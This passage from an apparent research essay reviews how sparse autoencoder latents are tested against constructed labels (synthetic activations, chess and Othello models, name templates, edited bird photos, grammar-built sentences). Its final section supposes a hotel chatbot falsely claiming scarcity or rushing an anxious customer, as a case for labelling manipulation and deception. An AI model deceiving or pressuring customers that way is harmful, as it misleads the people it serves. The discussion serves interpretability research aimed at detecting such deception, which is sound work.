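| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

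Sparse probing did best overall, and Chanin considers it reasonably well calibrated because it tracks the direction match. But the last column matters more for checking descriptions, since a description is a claim about when a latent fires. Sparse probing does poorly on that column because its classifier learns its own threshold, so it doesn't penalize latents that fire too often. Its scores also saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder scored above 99% accuracy on single directions, although their direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

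The other two tests did worse. At the standard setting of 10 latents, targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no relation to the direction match. Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable at the same setting, but it ranked a perfect autoencoder, which Chanin built from the true directions and strengths, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

These correlations partly depend on the artificial data. When Chanin changed how often or how strongly the directions were active, the correlation for spurious correlation removal ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. But each figure comes from only five trained autoencoders. If a test were unrelated to quality, a rank correlation over five items would have a standard deviation of 0.5, so some of this range may be due to chance.

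Chanin couldn't test description scoring in this way, because the artificial activations don't come from any text. The most common automated check of descriptions therefore has no comparable validation. As a partial substitute, Chanin damaged a real Gemma autoencoder in known ways. The version with random weights, described earlier, had a description score of 0.694, compared with 0.790 for the original. Shuffling the original's decoder directions among the latents left the score at 0.790, because description scoring depends only on when latents fire. An autoencoder can therefore have a good description score even if its latents' directions are completely wrong, which would matter to anyone using them for steering.

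### Board games and a sentence template

With board games, researchers can study a real network and still have exact labels. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small language models, one trained on 16 million chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games. The models receive only lists of moves, but a program can replay them to work out the board. This gives 768 yes-or-no labels per position in chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 in Othello.

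Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and scored them in two ways. Coverage finds the best latent for each property $g$ in a list $G$ and averages the results:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\,\max_{i,\,t}\; F_1(\text{latent } i \text{ with threshold } t;\; g).$$

The other score, board reconstruction, measures how well all latents with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property can fill in the boards of 1,000 new games. A latent that fires only on one common arrangement of pieces has low recall for each piece, so it adds little to coverage, but it can still help reconstruct the board.

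Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that both scores depend on which properties the researchers thought to list. Suppose a latent fires whenever the opponent has a disc on a certain square, but the list has only "black disc" and "white disc". The labels are exact, but they are for a different concept. Because the opponent is black about half the time, the latent's precision, recall and F1 for "black disc" are all about 0.50.

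More recent work has labelled the moves themselves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) divides illegal Othello moves into three classes: playing on an occupied square, playing where no opposing disc is captured, and playing out of turn. Probes could tell these classes apart. Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labels and flags moves after which the activations change less than usual. Its AUROC was about 0.68 on the original activations and about 0.75 on the latents of the best of eight autoencoder designs. Several designs beat the original activations, so the improvement probably isn't just a result of selecting the best one. The rules determine which moves are illegal, so label errors can't explain the gap between 0.75 and 1. But the detector uses all the latents together, so its score doesn't validate any individual latent.

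Exact labels for an Othello board don't guarantee that a model tracks the board. Cao and colleagues cite a model, trained on championship games, that predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same position.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used sentences closer to ordinary language, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Each sentence has three attributes: the repeated name, the other name and which comes first. An earlier study had found that GPT-2 uses these attributes to do the task, which is independent evidence that they are the right ones to look for.

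Makelov and colleagues first worked out what a good set of features could achieve. For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations over the sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average:

$$u_{\text{other}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\,a \mid \text{other name is Mary}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,a\,].$$

To change "Mary" to "Alex" inside the model, Makelov and colleagues subtracted Mary's vector and added Alex's. They counted the edit as a success if the model's next word was the same as when they inserted activations from a real sentence about Alex. They then tried to make the same edits by swapping an autoencoder's latents. An autoencoder with one latent for every combination of names and order could pass this test trivially, because swapping that latent would replace everything at once. So they also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced.

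Two newer autoencoder designs came close to the supervised vectors, especially when the researchers chose the latents that best reproduced the target activation. They did less well when the researchers chose the latents with the highest F1 for the attribute. These autoencoders had trained on the template sentences. Standard autoencoders trained on ordinary web text, which are more like those that safety researchers use, did worse. Makelov and colleagues say that their tasks are formulaic and finding the right attributes for each new task takes work.

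### Photographs that differ in one attribute

A latent can match a label because of something that usually accompanies the concept. Klotz and colleagues found a latent that best matched "sports ball", but the four photographs that activated it most strongly were all related to tennis, and one had no visible ball. Removing the ball from a tennis photograph would show whether the latent responds to the ball or to the setting.

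Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make 2,933 pairs of bird photographs that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or striped belly. They also made 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes, one with an object and one without it. The test has two stages. The first matches latents to each attribute on ordinary labelled photographs, and it can assign several latents to one attribute:

1. Choose the latent that best fits the positive examples, giving more weight to precision than to recall.
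2. Remove the positives on which that latent fires.
3. Choose the latent that best fits the remaining positives.
4. Stop when another latent no longer improves the overall F1, or after three latents.

The attribute counts as detected if any of the chosen latents fires. Suppose one latent fires on 40 of 100 striped bellies, another fires on a different 40, and neither has false positives. Each has an F1 of 0.57 alone, but together they have 0.89. This rule works well when latents divide a concept into separate cases. It works less well in Klotz and colleagues' example, where one latent responds to stripes and another to the belly. Detecting a striped belly would require both to fire, and the rule would also count birds with striped wings.

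In the second stage, they check whether the matched latents respond in the right direction to the edits. For one pair of photographs and one attribute, let

$$\delta = (1 \text{ if any matched latent fires after the edit, else } 0) - (1 \text{ if any fires before, else } 0).$$

The score is the average $\delta$ for attributes the edit added minus the average for those it removed. Perfect latents would score 2 on the birds, where each edit replaces one attribute with another, and 1 on the scenes, where edits only remove objects. Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero on both.

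The mismatch described earlier, in which larger autoencoders matched labels better but responded less well to edits, is not universal and was clearest for one design on the birds. Another design, which learns nested sets of latents, responded best to the object edits at 2,048 latents, the second-largest size. With a different image model, it responded best to the bird edits at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, which seems reasonable for their image models. But their largest autoencoder had 4,096 latents, so the advice may not apply to language models, whose autoencoders usually have at least 16,000.

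How well latents matched the labels also did not reliably predict how they responded to edits. Across autoencoders, the two scores were positively correlated on the birds. On the scenes, they were almost uncorrelated when several latents could match an object, and negatively correlated when only one could.

Some of these labels are still wrong. Human reviewers rejected 36% of the object-removal pairs that had passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still there. Reviewers checked every pair of scenes that stayed in the dataset, but for the birds they checked only the pairs that the automatic check had flagged. A later blind check suggests that roughly 10% of the unflagged bird pairs are faulty. If 10% of the edits had no effect, perfect latents would score 1.8 instead of 2.

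Latents matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone also changed in about 21% of cases on the birds and 12% on the scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. The 21% rate seems high for a test that depends on changing only one attribute, though imperfect edits, rather than the latents, may have caused some of these changes.

### Good detection without selective control

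Edited pairs separate a concept, in the test data, from the concepts it usually occurs with. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, instead controlled how often concepts occurred together in the autoencoder's training data. They wrote a grammar that produces sentences with a known voice, tense, sentiment and topic, such as "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." They could then choose, for example, how strongly positive sentiment correlated with science. They trained autoencoders on the activations these sentences produced in two language models.

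Most methods, including probes trained with labels, recovered the concepts less well once the correlation rose above about 0.5. The autoencoders otherwise looked good by standard measures of detection. Most latents responded to only one concept, and together the latents contained all the information about the four concepts. However, it took at least ten latents to capture most of the information about a concept.

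Mueller and colleagues then steered the models by setting one latent to five times its highest normal value. Probes on the final layer measured how much this changed each concept, and selectivity compares the intended change with all the others:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\text{change in the latent's own concept}|}{\sum |\text{change in each unrelated concept}|} .$$

Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 for 11 of the 12 reported combinations of autoencoder design, language model and correlation, and 0.62 for the other. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. They are spread across seven to nine unrelated values (such as "past tense" or "news"), so each changes about half as much as the target on average. Selectivity was about as low when the concepts were nearly uncorrelated in training.

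The side effects were at least predictable, because changing two latents at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Latents can therefore each affect several concepts without interfering with each other.

Mueller and colleagues chose the latents for steering by their estimated influence on a concept, not by how well they detected it. Their result therefore shows that an autoencoder can do well on detection measures without offering selective control, but not that the best detector of a concept steers badly. The sentences are also very simple, and their grammar takes positive and negative phrases from lists, so a latent for the word "brilliant" could partly be mistaken for a latent for positive sentiment. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that testing four concepts in such narrow text can show how steering fails but not how often in practice.

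### From constructed concepts to natural ones

To conclude from success on constructed examples that a method will work on natural concepts, a researcher needs three premises:

1. The labels on the constructed examples are correct.
2. The method recovers the constructed concepts.
3. The constructed examples are like natural ones in every way that affects whether the method works.

Construction makes the first premise nearly certain, and an experiment can establish the second. The third is much harder to support. *SynthSAEBench* assumes that every feature is a straight direction, which may not be true of all concepts in language models. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that it may overlook important properties. A latent that reliably detects a knight on f3 is therefore good evidence that autoencoders can find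 some concepts a model has learned, but very weak evidence that they will find deception.

Failure can be more informative because drawing a conclusion from it requires a different third premise, that the constructed examples are at least as easy as natural ones. *SynthSAEBench* relies on this premise. Autoencoders assume that activations are sums of a few directions, and if they fail when this is exactly true, they are unlikely to succeed when it is only roughly true.

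I think this argument is good but not conclusive, because the artificial data may be harder in other ways.

*SynthSAEBench* estimates that the directions in its artificial data overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. If real models of that size have far fewer features, an autoencoder could do better on them than on the artificial data.

The perfect autoencoder did not score highest on spurious correlation removal, so a higher score does not always mean a better autoencoder. This failure is hard to attribute to the artificial activations alone, because the drop in scores with more training, mentioned earlier, occurred on a real model.

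### Why a striped belly is easier than manipulation

To build examples of a concept, one must be able to change it while leaving everything else alone, and then confirm that the change worked. A striped belly meets both conditions because an editing program can repaint the belly without touching the wings or the background, and anyone can check the result by looking at it.

Researchers can label some forms of manipulation in a similar way. Suppose a hotel's chatbot tells a customer, "Only two rooms are left at this price." A researcher can make a pair of conversations by changing the booking record in the system prompt from two rooms to 40. The reply is identical in both, so its style can't distinguish them, and the label for "false claim of scarcity" is exact. A latent could still pass by responding to any mismatch between a record and a reply, so the test also needs harmless mismatches,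 such as a wrong room number.

Labels for manipulation and intent to mislead are harder to construct. A hotel's chatbot might truthfully tell an anxious customer that only two rooms are left, in order to rush them, and people would disagree about whether that is manipulative. Editing the booking record can make the chatbot's statement false, but it doesn't give the model an intention to mislead. Researchers can try to train a model organism to have that intention, but they then have to confirm that the training worked.

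Mueller and colleagues could combine any tense with any topic because neither depends on the other. Manipulation, however, works through tactics such as false claims, flattery and false urgency, and if a researcher removes all of them from a conversation, there may be no manipulation left. More careful editing can't solve this problem. A researcher can still vary each tactic separately and test latents on the results, but a latent that passes the booking test should be described as detecting false claims of scarcity, not manipulation.
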